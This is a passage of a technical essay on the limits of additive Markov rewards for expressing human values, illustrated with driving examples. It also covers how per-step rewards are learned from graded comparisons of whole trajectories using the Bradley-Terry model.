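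A plain sum can get the order right. With −3 for the scrape and 1 for the apology, the totals are 1, 0, −2 and −3. But the amounts are wrong, which matters when consideration competes with another value. If knocking takes time that the driver values at 2 on the same scale, she should walk on after a scrape according to the plain sum, but knock according to the original scores.

### Putting the past into the state

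The standard reply is to add the missing information to the state, as with the carsick driver at the bridge. In the promise example, the modeller can split Mill Lane into "Mill Lane, promised Ann" and "Mill Lane, promised Ben". Turning left then earns 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, and turning right earns the reverse. With all other rewards set to 0, the totals match the judgement exactly.

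The same fix works for the other examples, though they need different amounts of memory. On a larger map, each road segment may need a separate version for each thing the state has to record.

| Judgement | What the state records | Versions of each state |
|---|---|---|
| Promise to Ann or Ben | Nobody, Ann or Ben | 3 |
| Strict alternation | Who drove last, if anyone | 3 |
| Equal shares over 60 days | Ann's days minus Ben's, from −60 to 60 | 121 |
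| At most three runs | 0, 1, 2, 3 or more than 3 | 5 |
| Apology after harm | Whether there was a scrape | 2 |

As the table shows, two ideas of fairness that sound alike can require quite different information about the past. Strict alternation requires remembering only what happened yesterday, while equal shares require a running balance.

The memory required also grows quickly when several promises can be outstanding at once. On the 714-segment Shanghai map, tracking one promise to Ann or Ben would require 2,142 states. If the driver could owe lifts to any combination of ten friends, each segment would need 2¹⁰ versions, for a total of 731,136 states. The observer would also need another source of information about the promises, because a log that records road segments but not phone calls does not show which version of Mill Lane the driver was on.

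### How much memory is too much?

If the state may include the whole history, a sum of per-step rewards can reproduce any scoring of routes. This is because two routes that have separated never share a state again, so the transition system becomes a tree. With three exits at every junction, there are 59,049 routes of ten turns. Each could have its own score, so a judgement about one route would give no information about the others.

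This is partly why Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied rewards that depend only on the present. They doubt that general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with length.

A modeller can still score whole trajectories without treating each one as unique if some description makes them comparable. In *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025) learn from a single grade that a person gives at the end of each episode. They describe every trajectory by a known list of features, which determine the probability of each grade. One feature could be whether the driver kept a promise. A grade for one trip then helps predict the grades of other trips with similar features.

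This moves the difficulty to choosing the features, and planning remains hard. In Elahi and colleagues' setting, the best policy may depend on the whole history so far. Elahi and colleagues suggest searching only among policies that depend on the present state, because policies with memory often become intractable over long horizons. A driver restricted in this way could learn that keeping promises earns good grades but still be unable to keep its promises.

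Enlarging the state is a good reply when the modeller can say in advance what the state should record, and when it records little enough that different trajectories can share states. Further judgements could refute the claim that reliability depends on the route and on whom she has promised a lift, but they could not refute the claim if it said "whatever else turns out to matter" instead of "whom she has promised a lift".

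### What no reward on the given states can express

Abel and colleagues asked how general such failures are. They considered three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories of equal length. For each, they proved that some combinations of task and environment have no matching reward.

One of their examples, in which an agent with two states and two actions should take each action in exactly one state, has the same structure as the promise. Whatever reward each step receives, the two trips on which the driver keeps her word have the same combined reward as the two on which she breaks it, because both pairs contain the same four steps. The trips with kept promises therefore cannot both earn more than the trips with broken ones. Another example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state records only the agent's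 position. Bowling and colleagues note that these results apply to rewards that are Markov in the same state space as the environment, so they don't rule out the repair. On the grid, adding the last direction to the state would be enough.

In a small experiment, Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and checked how many of these sets some reward could express. The fraction was below one in nearly all settings, and it fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The failures are therefore not confined to contrived cases, but because human values are not random sets of policies, the experiment doesn't show how often human values can't be expressed by a reward.

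Their algorithms are more directly useful here. Each judgement that one trajectory is better than another is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, such as a > b. Linear programming can find rewards that satisfy all the inequalities, or show that none exist, in polynomial time. A modeller could therefore check whether a set of comparisons is consistent with additivity before learning from them. People make mistakes when comparing trajectories, though, so a real check would have to allow some inequalities to fail.

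They also found that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This limit matters if rewards learned on one map are to be used on another.

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study particular kinds of task that people might care about. Skalse and Abate too require a reward to rank all policies correctly. If the reward only had to make one chosen deterministic policy optimal, a suitable one would always exist.

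Their result on several objectives bears on how an agent combines values. Suppose each objective has its own per-step reward, and some rule ranks policies by their expected totals on all the objectives. Skalse and Abate prove that a single per-step reward can reproduce this ranking only if the ranking amounts to a weighted sum of the objectives. That excludes rules such as these, except in trivial cases:

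- maximise one objective, provided that another reaches a threshold;
- maximise whichever objective is doing worst;
- satisfy as many thresholds as possible;
- satisfy objectives in strict order of priority.

The theorem gives the linear-weights assumption some support, because anyone who accepts per-step rewards for each value and for the agent's overall preferences has little choice but to combine the values linearly. The theorem allows negative weights, though, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues exclude. It also shows that the two assumptions together rule out some ordinary preferences, such as a driver's wish to arrive as fast as possible within a fuel budget.

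The rule about the worst-off objective resembles fairness between Ann and Ben if each objective counts one person's days off. But the rule compares expected totals, so tossing a coin every morning would satisfy it perfectly, even if Ann lost every toss and drove all week. People who object to that are judging the actual sequence of drivers.

Keeping the rewards separate also increases expressive power. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several rewards per step can characterise any set of deterministic policies. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' model also has several rewards per step, but it loses the extra expressive power because it uses weights to combine them into one.

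Skalse and Abate's modal tasks depend on what an agent could have done as well as on what it did. Their example is the instruction that one should always be able to return to the start. Similarly, a doctor on call may want to stay within twenty minutes of the hospital, even on evenings when nobody calls her. On a fixed map, an ordinary reward can capture this because each road segment is either close enough or not. If a bridge closes, the same reward becomes wrong, although what she cares about hasn't changed. Skalse and Abate prove that a modal task has an equivalent ordinary reward for any one transition function, but that no ordinary reward works for all transition functions unless the task didn't really depend on what was possible. Freedom and security seem to be partly modal in this sense, so rewards for them may need relearning whenever the transition function changes.

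### Caring about a function of the total

Sometimes each step adds to a total, but the value of that total is not a sum of per-step values. The delivery driver's runs add up, but her shift is judged by whether the total exceeds three. In economics, the usual example is risk aversion, where each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before.

Skalse and Abate show that per-step rewards cannot express this either. If two rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same way, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, the totals under one must be a rescaled and shifted version of the totals under the other. No reward can therefore have totals equal to the logarithm of another reward's totals, for example. They acknowledge that the theorem covers sequences of states that could never occur, and that more transformations are possible when only the trajectories of a particular environment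 count. Any transformation is possible if the environment's transitions form a tree, as they do when the state includes the whole history. But they object that the resulting reward would require detailed knowledge of the environment and would not induce the same behaviour in another one.

In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) model such agents as maximising the expected value of U(G), where G is the undiscounted sum of the agent's rewards and U is an increasing function. In their example, a person can take 50 euros for certain or a gamble that pays either 150 euros or nothing. They expect most people to gamble if they have already earned 1,000 euros and to take the safe option if they have earned nothing. The options are the same in both cases, so the choice depends on the past, but only through the amount earned so far.

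Adding this running total to the state makes the best policy memoryless again, but the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Lazzati and Metelli therefore round the rewards to a grid. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a trip has 50 steps, rounding to the nearest hundredth leaves about 5,000 possible totals. On the Shanghai map, this gives roughly 3.6 million states, far fewer than the number of routes.

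They also asked 15 lab members what they would do in a five-step problem, given the state, the step and the amount earned so far. Ten people's answers depended on the past. The sample is small, and mentioning the amount earned may have encouraged people to take it into account.

For a single value on a deterministic road map, this kind of non-linearity is harmless because U makes no difference to behaviour, as with the driver who had a train to catch. It matters in the other examples, because the score for the limit stays the same between one run and three, and the best balance between Ann and Ben is in the middle.

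### Values with different time horizons

Even values that satisfy memorylessness separately may violate it together. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent who chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, because the agent cares mostly about playing today. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9, because its benefits come later anyway. Adding up the two discounted sums gives these values:

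| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But the same table applies each day, so the agent keeps postponing work and always plays, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. He assumes that each objective, and the agent's overall preferences, satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and are consistent over time, so today's preferences about tomorrow agree with tomorrow's. He also assumes that the agent is indifferent between two options whenever all its objectives are. From these assumptions and two technical conditions, he shows that the overall discount factor must equal the discount factor of every objective. If the objectives have different discount factors, no overall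 preference can meet all the conditions.

His solution is again to enlarge the state, with one extra parameter for each objective. In the example, carrying the discounts forward would be enough. From today's point of view, tomorrow's play counts for half and tomorrow's work for nine tenths. An agent that still uses those weights tomorrow gets 2.70 from working and 2.68 from playing one more day, so it sticks to its plan.

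Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' additivity assumption avoids the conflict because it doesn't discount any value. The conflict would arise if a modeller discounted comfort but not sustainability, which might seem reasonable.

### Reward machines and norms

If the state must record something about earlier steps, a reward machine can help by keeping that memory separate from the environment's state. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) defines a reward machine as having a finite set of internal states and a rule that updates the internal state after each step in the environment. Each change of internal state determines which reward function applies.

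In the promise example, the machine's internal states are "no promise", "owes Ann a lift" and "owes Ben a lift". A phone call moves the machine out of "no promise", and the driver earns a reward if she arrives at Ann's while the machine is in "owes Ann a lift". Combining each road segment with each internal state gives the same enlarged state space as before, so the rewards are still additive. But the modeller writes the rule only once, and it works on any map that marks phone calls and destinations.

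Linear temporal logic expresses conditions on a whole trajectory, using operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The promise to Ann becomes

always (promised Ann → eventually at Ann's)

which is true of a trajectory if every promise to Ann is followed at some point by an arrival at her place. In Subramani and colleagues' comparison, the score of a policy is the probability that such a formula is true. This suits duties and limits, but a formula is either true or false, so someone who breaks five promises does no worse than someone who breaks one. A reward machine can impose a penalty for each.

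Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying objectives. They prove that reward machines, temporal logic and non-linear functions of Markov rewards can each express some objective that the other two cannot. The most expressive of the 17 can express every objective that those below them can, but the researchers suspect that none of these is practical to optimise in general. Abel and Ho list temporal logic and risk-sensitive objectives among the goal languages that express more than Markov rewards and still permit dynamic programming, the standard method of working out the best policy one step at a time.

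Norms in temporal logic can also be inferred from behaviour. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes work by Kasenberg and Scheutz that learns moral and social norms through inverse reinforcement learning. It criticises such reward-based methods for building norms into the learned reward instead of extracting them, and describes a later alternative by Kasenberg and colleagues that infers explicit norms in linear temporal logic. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz compared reward-based and norm-based training in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (2018).

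Suppose the driver keeps every promise for a month, and half of her promises are to Ann. An observer who fits a reward to the original states will see her turn left half the time and conclude that she doesn't care which way she turns. An observer who looks for norms, and has the phone calls in the data, can find the rule that she goes where she promised to go. This rule is easy to read and to apply elsewhere, but it doesn't specify how much travel time she would give up to keep her word, which is needed to estimate a value system.

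### Organic unities and the shape of a life

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued more generally that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. He called such wholes organic unities. His main example is the awareness of a beautiful object. He thought this had great value, even though the object and the awareness each had little on their own. He also thought that a crime followed by punishment might be less bad than the crime alone, even though the punishment adds suffering.

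David Velleman applied a similar thought to time in *Well-Being and Time* (1991). Many people think a life that starts badly and steadily improves is better than one that starts well and steadily declines, even if both contain the same total well-being. An undiscounted sum has to treat the two as equal. Velleman's explanation is that later events can change the meaning of earlier ones. In one of his examples, a person finds happiness after ten unhappy years of marriage, either with someone else after a divorce or in the same marriage once it has matured. He thinks the life in which the marriage lasts may be better, even if the two lives are equally good at every moment, because the bad years then contributed to the later happiness.

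A defender of additivity can question whether the moments are equally good. Someone whose life is improving probably also feels hope and some pride, and once these are counted, the improving life may have the higher total. This is plausible for many real lives, but it doesn't answer Velleman's argument, because he stipulates that the moments are equally good.

The better defence is to describe the parts more fully. Turning left after promising Ann a lift is a different act from turning left after promising Ben one, and there is no reason to give them the same value. John Broome defends this approach in *Weighing Goods* (1991) and addresses the worry that it could make any preference fit. He proposes counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Having promised a lift passes this test, but having made the call on a Tuesday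 normally doesn't. Moore might reply that turning left has the same intrinsic value in both cases and that the extra value belongs to the whole. This makes no difference to the trajectory model, because adding the extra value to the last step gives the same totals.

I find this defence convincing for promises, turns and apologies, where a few facts about the past are enough.

Adding information to the state works less well for Velleman's example of a marriage, because the state would have to record whether the later happiness resulted from the earlier trouble, and a log of states and actions does not contain that.

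## Learning per-step rewards from comparisons of whole trajectories

A person who knows a town can usually say which of two routes is more sustainable, but not how much a single turn contributes to that judgement. If the judgement is additive, comparing two routes means comparing two sums of per-step rewards. With enough comparisons, a learner can work out the rewards.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn per-step rewards from comparisons of whole trajectories, separately for each value. They adapt a method from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), which learns policies by estimating a reward model from choices between pairs of trajectories. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues care more about the rewards than the policy, because they want the rewards to be an explicit account of what a value means.

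### From two totals to one number

Let R(τ) be the sum of the per-step rewards along trajectory τ. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns two such totals into a number between 0 and 1:

p = exp R(τ) / (exp R(τ) + exp R(τ′))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp R(τ) shows that p depends only on the difference between the totals:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(τ) − R(τ′))))

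| R(τ) − R(τ′) | p |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.998 |

Researchers normally read p as the probability that a person will prefer τ, which implies that people make more mistakes when the totals are close. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues instead treat p as a grade, assuming that the expert's label y for each pair is exactly what the formula yields for the true alignments. A label of 0.55 then means that the first route is slightly better, and the expert would give the same label every time. Neither interpretation establishes whether people's judgements follow the totals at all.

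The curve is almost flat at both ends, so the units of reward matter. A difference of 6 gives a label of 0.9975 and a difference of 7 gives 0.9991, and no expert could reliably tell these apart. If the reward for efficiency were minus one per minute, a route that took 20 minutes longer would get almost the same label as one that took an hour longer. The labels contain usable information about the size of the differences only if most totals differ by a few units or less. For the road map, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues divide fuel, discomfort and time by the highest total for any path. This keeps the differences small, though they do it to put the three on similar scales.

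### How a comparison reaches a single step

The learner starts with arbitrary rewards, uses them to predict each label, and adjusts them to improve the predictions. It measures the error on one comparison by the cross-entropy loss:

ℓ = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

This is smallest when p = y. The total loss is the average over all comparisons.

To see how the loss affects a single step, let d be the difference R(τ) − R(τ′). When d increases slightly, log p rises at the rate 1 − p and log(1 − p) falls at the rate p. The loss therefore changes at the rate

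−[y(1 − p) − (1 − y)p] = p − y

Since each total is a sum, raising the reward for one step raises the total by the same amount each time the step occurs. If the step (s, a) occurs n times in τ and n′ times in τ′, then

∂ℓ/∂R(s, a) = (p − y)(n − n′)

Gradient descent moves each reward a small distance in the direction opposite to the gradient. Suppose the learner predicts a probability of 0.50 that the first route is better, and the expert says 0.55. The update raises the reward of every step that occurs once and only on the first route by the same small amount, and lowers the reward of every step that occurs once and only on the second by that amount. It doesn't change the rewards of steps that both routes share.

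A single comparison therefore doesn't show which step made the first route better. We can work that out from several comparisons whose routes share steps. If routes through Mill Lane keep doing better than predicted, whatever else they contain, the estimated reward for turning into Mill Lane keeps rising. The estimates for the other steps on those routes rise too, but they fall back when those steps appear on other routes that do worse than predicted.

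A neural network does not store a separate reward for each step. It computes the reward from features of the step, such as road type or fuel consumption, using adjustable parameters θ. The gradient then adds up the effect of θ on every step of each route:

∂ℓ/∂θ = (p − y) [Σ ∂R(s, a)/∂θ over τ − Σ ∂R(s, a)/∂θ over τ′]

A change in θ that raises the reward for one quiet street also raises it for similar streets, so the learner can score roads that no expert has compared.

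### The grounding algorithm

For each value, the algorithm of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues takes a set of graded comparisons and trains one reward network as follows.

1. Give the network's parameters starting values.
2. Pick a batch of comparisons.
3. For each pair, add up the network's rewards along both trajectories and compute p.
4. Change the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.
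5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds.

The networks for all the values together form the grounding. The update formula printed in the paper omits the minus sign of the loss. Following it literally would make the predictions worse in every round, but the paper's text correctly describes gradient descent on the loss.

On the Shanghai map, each network has only three weights, for fuel, discomfort and time, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The firefighter simulation has more complicated rewards, so its networks have three hidden layers and an output between −1 and 1. The algorithm recovered the simulated rewards almost perfectly on the map and reasonably well in the firefighter simulation.

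### Three routes worked backwards

A small example shows how much two comparisons can reveal. Suppose a road segment's sustainability depends on the minutes the engine runs and the litres it burns, with true weights of −0.1 per minute and −0.4 per litre. Because rewards add up across segments, a route's sustainability depends only on its total minutes and litres.

| Route | Minutes | Litres | Score |
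|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 10 | 1 | −1.0 − 0.4 = −1.4 |
| Back road | 12 | 0.5 | −1.2 − 0.2 = −1.4 |
| Motorway | 8 | 2 | −0.8 − 0.8 = −1.6 |

The expert grades the ring road 0.5 against the back road and about 0.55 against the motorway. To recover the weights, the learner first turns each grade y back into a difference between scores, log(y/(1 − y)). This gives 0 for the first comparison and log(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2 for the second.

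The ring road takes 2 minutes less than the back road but half a litre more. Compared with the motorway, it takes 2 minutes more but a litre less. With w₁ as the weight for minutes and w₂ as the weight for litres,

−2w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 0

2w₁ − w₂ = 0.2

The first equation gives w₂ = 4w₁. Putting this into the second gives −2w₁ = 0.2, so w₁ = −0.1 and w₂ = −0.4. The learner can now score routes that the expert has never seen. A route that takes 9 minutes and uses 1.2 litres scores −1.38, slightly better than all three.

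Gradient descent reaches the same weights less directly. Suppose both weights start at 0 and the learning rate is 1. The prediction for the ring road against the motorway is then 0.05 too low, so the weights move by 0.05 times the differences in minutes and litres, to 0.1 and −0.05. The weight for minutes now has the wrong sign, because the ring road took longer than the motorway and still got the better grade. With these weights, the prediction for the ring road against the back road is 0.44 instead of 0.5. Correcting that error brings the weights to about −0.01 and −0.02, and many further rounds bring them to −0.1 and −0.4.

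The result is sensitive to small errors in the grades. If the expert says 0.60 instead of 0.55 for the motorway, both weights about double. If she says 0.52 instead of 0.50 for the back road, the weights become −0.18 and −0.56, and a litre counts as much as about three minutes instead of four. Real experts would need to make many more than two comparisons for such errors to average out.

### What exact comparisons determine

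Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove three propositions about the ideal case, in which the expert's grades are exact, some setting of the network's parameters reproduces the true rewards, and training finds the lowest possible loss.

Their first proposition is about the trajectories in the data. Suppose a chain of comparisons connects any two of them, as when the expert compares the ring road with the back road and the back road with the motorway. Then the learned score of every trajectory in the data is its true score plus the same constant C:

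R̂(τ) = R(τ) + C

At the lowest loss, every prediction equals its label, so the learned difference in score between two compared routes equals the true difference. The ring road's score therefore has the same error as the back road's, and so do the scores of the motorway and every other route, because a chain of comparisons links them all.

Without the chain, different groups of routes could have different constants. If the expert compared northern routes only with each other and southern routes only with each other, the learned scores could rank every northern route above every southern one without contradicting any of her answers. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues choose their training pairs so that a chain exists.

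This argument does not use additivity. It would also work if the learner gave each trajectory a separate score, without per-step rewards. It therefore guarantees nothing about trajectories outside the data.

The second proposition concerns agents who weigh several values. It assumes that the learned score for each value equals the true score multiplied by a positive factor b, plus a constant. The constant may differ between values, but b must be the same for all of them. Every agent with linear weights then ranks the trajectories in the same order under the learned scores as under the true ones, because the weighted sum is only multiplied by b and shifted by a constant.

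The requirement of a common factor is important. For the driver who gives efficiency a weight of 2 and sustainability a weight of 1, the city route has alignments of −1.8 with efficiency and −2.0 with sustainability, and the highway has −2.1 and −1.2. Her totals change as follows when the learned scores are off.

| Learned scores | City route | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | −5.6 | −5.4 |
| Efficiency too high by 1, sustainability by 3 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
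| Efficiency doubled | −9.2 | −9.6 |

The highway is still ahead by 0.2 with the constants. Doubling only the efficiency scores puts the city route ahead, even though the learner still ranks the two routes correctly on each value.

Only the third proposition extends the result from trajectory totals to per-step rewards. If the reward is linear in p features of a step, like the minutes and litres above, and the expert compares p + 1 well-chosen trajectories with each other, then the learned reward equals the true reward for every state and action, and the constant C disappears.

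"Well-chosen" has a precise meaning here. For each trajectory, write down the totals of its p features followed by a 1. These rows form a square matrix, which must have rank p + 1, meaning that no row is a combination of the others. The three routes pass this test:

| Minutes | Litres | |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 |

The determinant is 1, and any nonzero value would work. If the motorway used 1.5 litres instead of 2, the determinant would be 0. Switching from one route to the next would then always trade 2 minutes for half a litre, all three routes would score −1.4, and every grade would be 0.5. Weights of zero would fit these grades as well as the true weights do.

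The condition can also fail when all trajectories have the same number of steps. Suppose each step has a fixed penalty in addition to those for its minutes and litres, so that one feature equals 1 for every step. That feature's total over a trajectory is the number of steps. If this number is the same for all trajectories, the feature's column is a multiple of the column of ones, and we cannot infer the fixed penalty from the comparisons. An error in this penalty is the undetectable error per step that can reverse rankings when somebody later applies the rewards to trips of different lengths.

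In practice, nobody knows in advance whether the reward is linear in the chosen features, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues expect to need far more than p + 1 comparisons. On the Shanghai map, four routes would be enough in principle, but they use 7,000 comparisons drawn from 2,500 trajectories.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave a linear reward ambiguous. This happens when a second environment contains differences between trajectories that no combination of differences in the first can reproduce. For example, if every route in a town trades minutes for litres of fuel at the same rate, a learner needs comparisons from another town to pin down how a driver weighs time against fuel.

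Larian and colleagues also give a procedure that selects informative environments, then informative questions within them. In their grid-world tests, the learned rewards led to optimal behaviour in environments that the procedure had not used. But the procedure assumes a teacher who already knows the true reward, so it shows how few questions can be enough; finding those questions is harder when the reward is unknown.

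### Yes-or-no answers and ratings

Many experts would rather say which route is better than grade the difference. Even from a person who never makes mistakes, such an answer gives only a linear inequality, as Larian and colleagues note. If the ring road is better than the motorway, then

2w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0

The true weights of −0.1 and −0.4 satisfy this inequality, but so do −1 and −4, and so do 1 and −1, which would reward the driver for taking longer. A grade of 0.55 replaces the inequality with an equation.

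Further yes-or-no answers would exclude more of these possibilities, but they could never determine the overall size of the weights, because multiplying both weights by ten leaves every inequality true. This doesn't matter for a single value, but with several values, each could end up scaled by a different factor, which is the problem in the second proposition.

The cross-entropy loss makes this worse. If the label for the ring road against the motorway is 1 instead of 0.55, the loss is 0.60 with the true weights and 0.13 with weights ten times as large. The loss keeps falling towards 0 as the weights grow, so their final size depends on when training stops or on an added penalty for large weights. On the Shanghai map, each network's weights must add up to 1, which already fixes their size, so the map is a poor test of how much the graded labels contribute.

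Mistakes can restore some of the lost information. If people choose at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, they pick the ring road over the motorway in about 55 per cent of answers, and we can calculate the difference of 0.2 from that frequency. An exact grade would provide the same information in one answer, but it takes about 400 comparisons to bring the standard error down to 2.5 percentage points, half the gap between 55 per cent and an even split.

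In their paper on societies, which uses ungraded labels, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn each group's weights together with the rewards. Doubling the rewards for efficiency and halving every group's weight for efficiency would leave all the rankings unchanged. So the weights by themselves don't show that a group cares more about efficiency than about comfort, though they can show that one group cares more about efficiency than another, because the groups share the same rewards.

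When exact grades are not available, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest having a person rate each trajectory from 1 to some maximum and using the ratings in place of the true alignments in the Bradley–Terry formula. If the ring road gets 4 for sustainability and the motorway 3, then y = 0.73. This makes one rating point the unit of the learned score, so a weighted sum of efficiency and sustainability treats a point on one scale as equivalent to a point on the other, even if the rater was stricter with one of them. Whole points are also too coarse to capture small differences, such as the 0.2 between these two routes.

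They also mention combining several people's preferences or ratings into a consensus label. If 11 of 20 residents think the ring road is more sustainable, one could set y to 0.55. But this label measures how much the residents disagree, not how much the routes differ in sustainability. If a route saves very little petrol, all 20 residents may still agree that it is more sustainable, and the label would then be 1.

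Another advantage of graded labels is that they can expose judgements that additive per-step rewards cannot fit. Suppose an expert grades the trips in the promised-lift example for reliability. A kept promise scores 1 more than a broken one, so it gets a grade of 0.73 when the two are compared. No rewards on the original states can fit this for promises to both Ann and Ben, so the learner ends up with equal rewards for the two turns and predicts 0.5 every time. Its loss stays at 0.69, although a learner that matched the grades would reach 0.58. With exact grades, a gap like this means that the model is wrong or the training is incomplete. With yes-or-no labels from people who sometimes err, the lowest achievable loss is unknown, so the same gap is harder to interpret.

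### How to divide the credit

Even perfect knowledge of the trajectories' total rewards may not determine the reward for each step. If two road segments always occur together, because no road joins or leaves between them, the totals determine only their combined reward. A combined reward of −1 could be −0.5 for each, or 9 for the first and −10 for the second. A side road at the junction would help separate the two rewards, since some trips could then include one segment without the other.

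Other ambiguities remain no matter how many side roads there are. Suppose a modeller adds 5 to the reward for every turn onto a bridge and subtracts 5 for every turn off it. Every trip that crosses the bridge keeps the same total, so comparing complete trips cannot detect the change. The change doesn't affect a driver who uses the rewards to choose between complete trips, but it matters to someone who uses them to find out which turns are sustainable or to score a trip that ends on the bridge.

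The third proposition avoids this by letting the reward depend only on a few known features. If minutes and litres are the only features, the reward cannot give the bridge a value of its own. The division of credit then depends on the choice of features as well as the expert's answers.

Another approach is to ask people for the reasons behind their choices. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) do this in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* because comparisons do not uniquely identify per-step rewards. Their simulated robot drives off-road to a goal while avoiding obstacles. A person watches two clips with the same start, goal and obstacles, chooses the better one, and ticks reasons such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". The dataset has 350 such queries.

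Their network turns each step's features into an internal representation and computes the step's reward from it. A second output uses the average representation over the preferred clip to predict which reasons the person ticked. The training loss has three parts: the usual cross-entropy for the choices, a cross-entropy for the reasons, and a penalty on rewards that are large or change abruptly from one step to the next. The clip's score is a discounted sum with a factor of 0.9, so training adjusts the eleventh step's reward only about 35 per cent as much as the first step's.

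Nayak and colleagues then trained robots on the ordinary task reward plus the learned reward, weighted at 0.1 or 0.2. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot reached the goal without a collision.

| Training of the reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3 | 68.3 |
| Choices and penalty | 75.0 | 81.7 |
| Choices, reasons and penalty | 78.3 | 73.3 |

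Adding reasons to the choices improved results at both weights, but adding the penalty instead improved them more, and the penalty alone at the higher weight gave the best result of all. In a blind comparison by three annotators, the penalty alone also scored about as well as the penalty with reasons. The robots stayed farthest from obstacles when training included both the penalty and reasons.

These results measure how well the robots drove, and a reward can produce good driving even if it divides credit wrongly among the steps. The reasons also contain little information about individual steps. A reason such as "safe clearance" applies to the whole clip and affects the rewards only through the representation that the two outputs share. The penalty selects one division of credit over another, but only by convention. If a person objects only to one terrible junction, her rewards might be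 −6 for that step and 0 for each of the two beside it. Wherever her choices allow it, the penalty favours −2 for each of the three steps instead, which does not match her judgement.

The same problem arises when developers train language models, where the steps are tokens (words or parts of words). According to Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most preference training uses a Bradley–Terry model that gives the whole answer a single score. For reasoning tasks, developers can also train an outcome reward model, which typically copies the whole answer's label, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, to every token and learns to predict it, so even a sound first line in a failed proof is labeled 0. Each prediction estimates whether the whole answer will be correct, so the predictions are not per-step rewards that can be added up. A simpler version averages the tokens'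 scores and converts the average into one probability. This is closer to the trajectory model because every token gets an equal share of the adjustment, but it uses an average instead of a total.

Process reward models use additional information, a separate label for each step of the reasoning. People can supply these labels, or, as Lambert notes, developers can let a model continue from an intermediate step and record how the answers turn out. The second method estimates the chance of success from each step onwards, as a value function does. If each step's reward were the change in that chance, the rewards would add up to the final result minus the initial chance. But a language model's state includes all the text so far, so per-step rewards can reproduce any scoring of answers, and their adding up is no evidence that the quality of an answer is additive.

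## What people judge when they compare two stretches of behaviour

A learner that fits per-step rewards to comparisons assumes that people add up the rewards within each trajectory and compare the totals. This is plausible for complete trips. But researchers often show people short clips, and someone who watches a clip may also consider where it leaves the driver, or whether she was driving sensibly. If the learner doesn't account for this, the rewards it infers for the steps in the clip will reflect something outside the clip.

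### Three scores for one clip

Suppose a driver wants to get home quickly along a straight road on which she can turn round anywhere. Each minute has a reward of −1, and the trip ends at home. Let V\*(s) be the highest total she can still earn from state s, which is −3 if she is three minutes away. Let Q\*(s, a) be the highest total she can earn if she first takes action a. Researchers have proposed three scores for a clip that starts in s₀ and ends in s_T:

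partial return = r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_T−1, a_T−1)

regret = [V\*(s₀) − Q\*(s₀, a₀)] + … + [V\*(s_T−1) − Q\*(s_T−1, a_T−1)]

bootstrapped return = partial return + V(s_T)

Partial return is the sum that the learning method assumes. Regret measures how far each action fell short of the best one, so lower is better. With the sign reversed, each term is the action's advantage, which is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. Bootstrapped return adds V, the person's own estimate of the return after the clip, which may be wrong. In all three models, the Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between two clips' scores into the probability of preferring one of them.

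The scores disagree about these two-minute clips, if we assume that the person's estimates are correct:

| Clip | Partial return | Regret | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 3 minutes away to 1 minute away | −2 | 0 | −3 |
| From 3 minutes away to 5 minutes away | −2 | 4 | −7 |
| From 9 minutes away to 7 minutes away | −2 | 0 | −9 |

All three clips have the same partial return. The first and third tie on regret because the driver heads straight home in both. The third has the lowest bootstrapped return because it leaves her farthest from home, even though she drives well.

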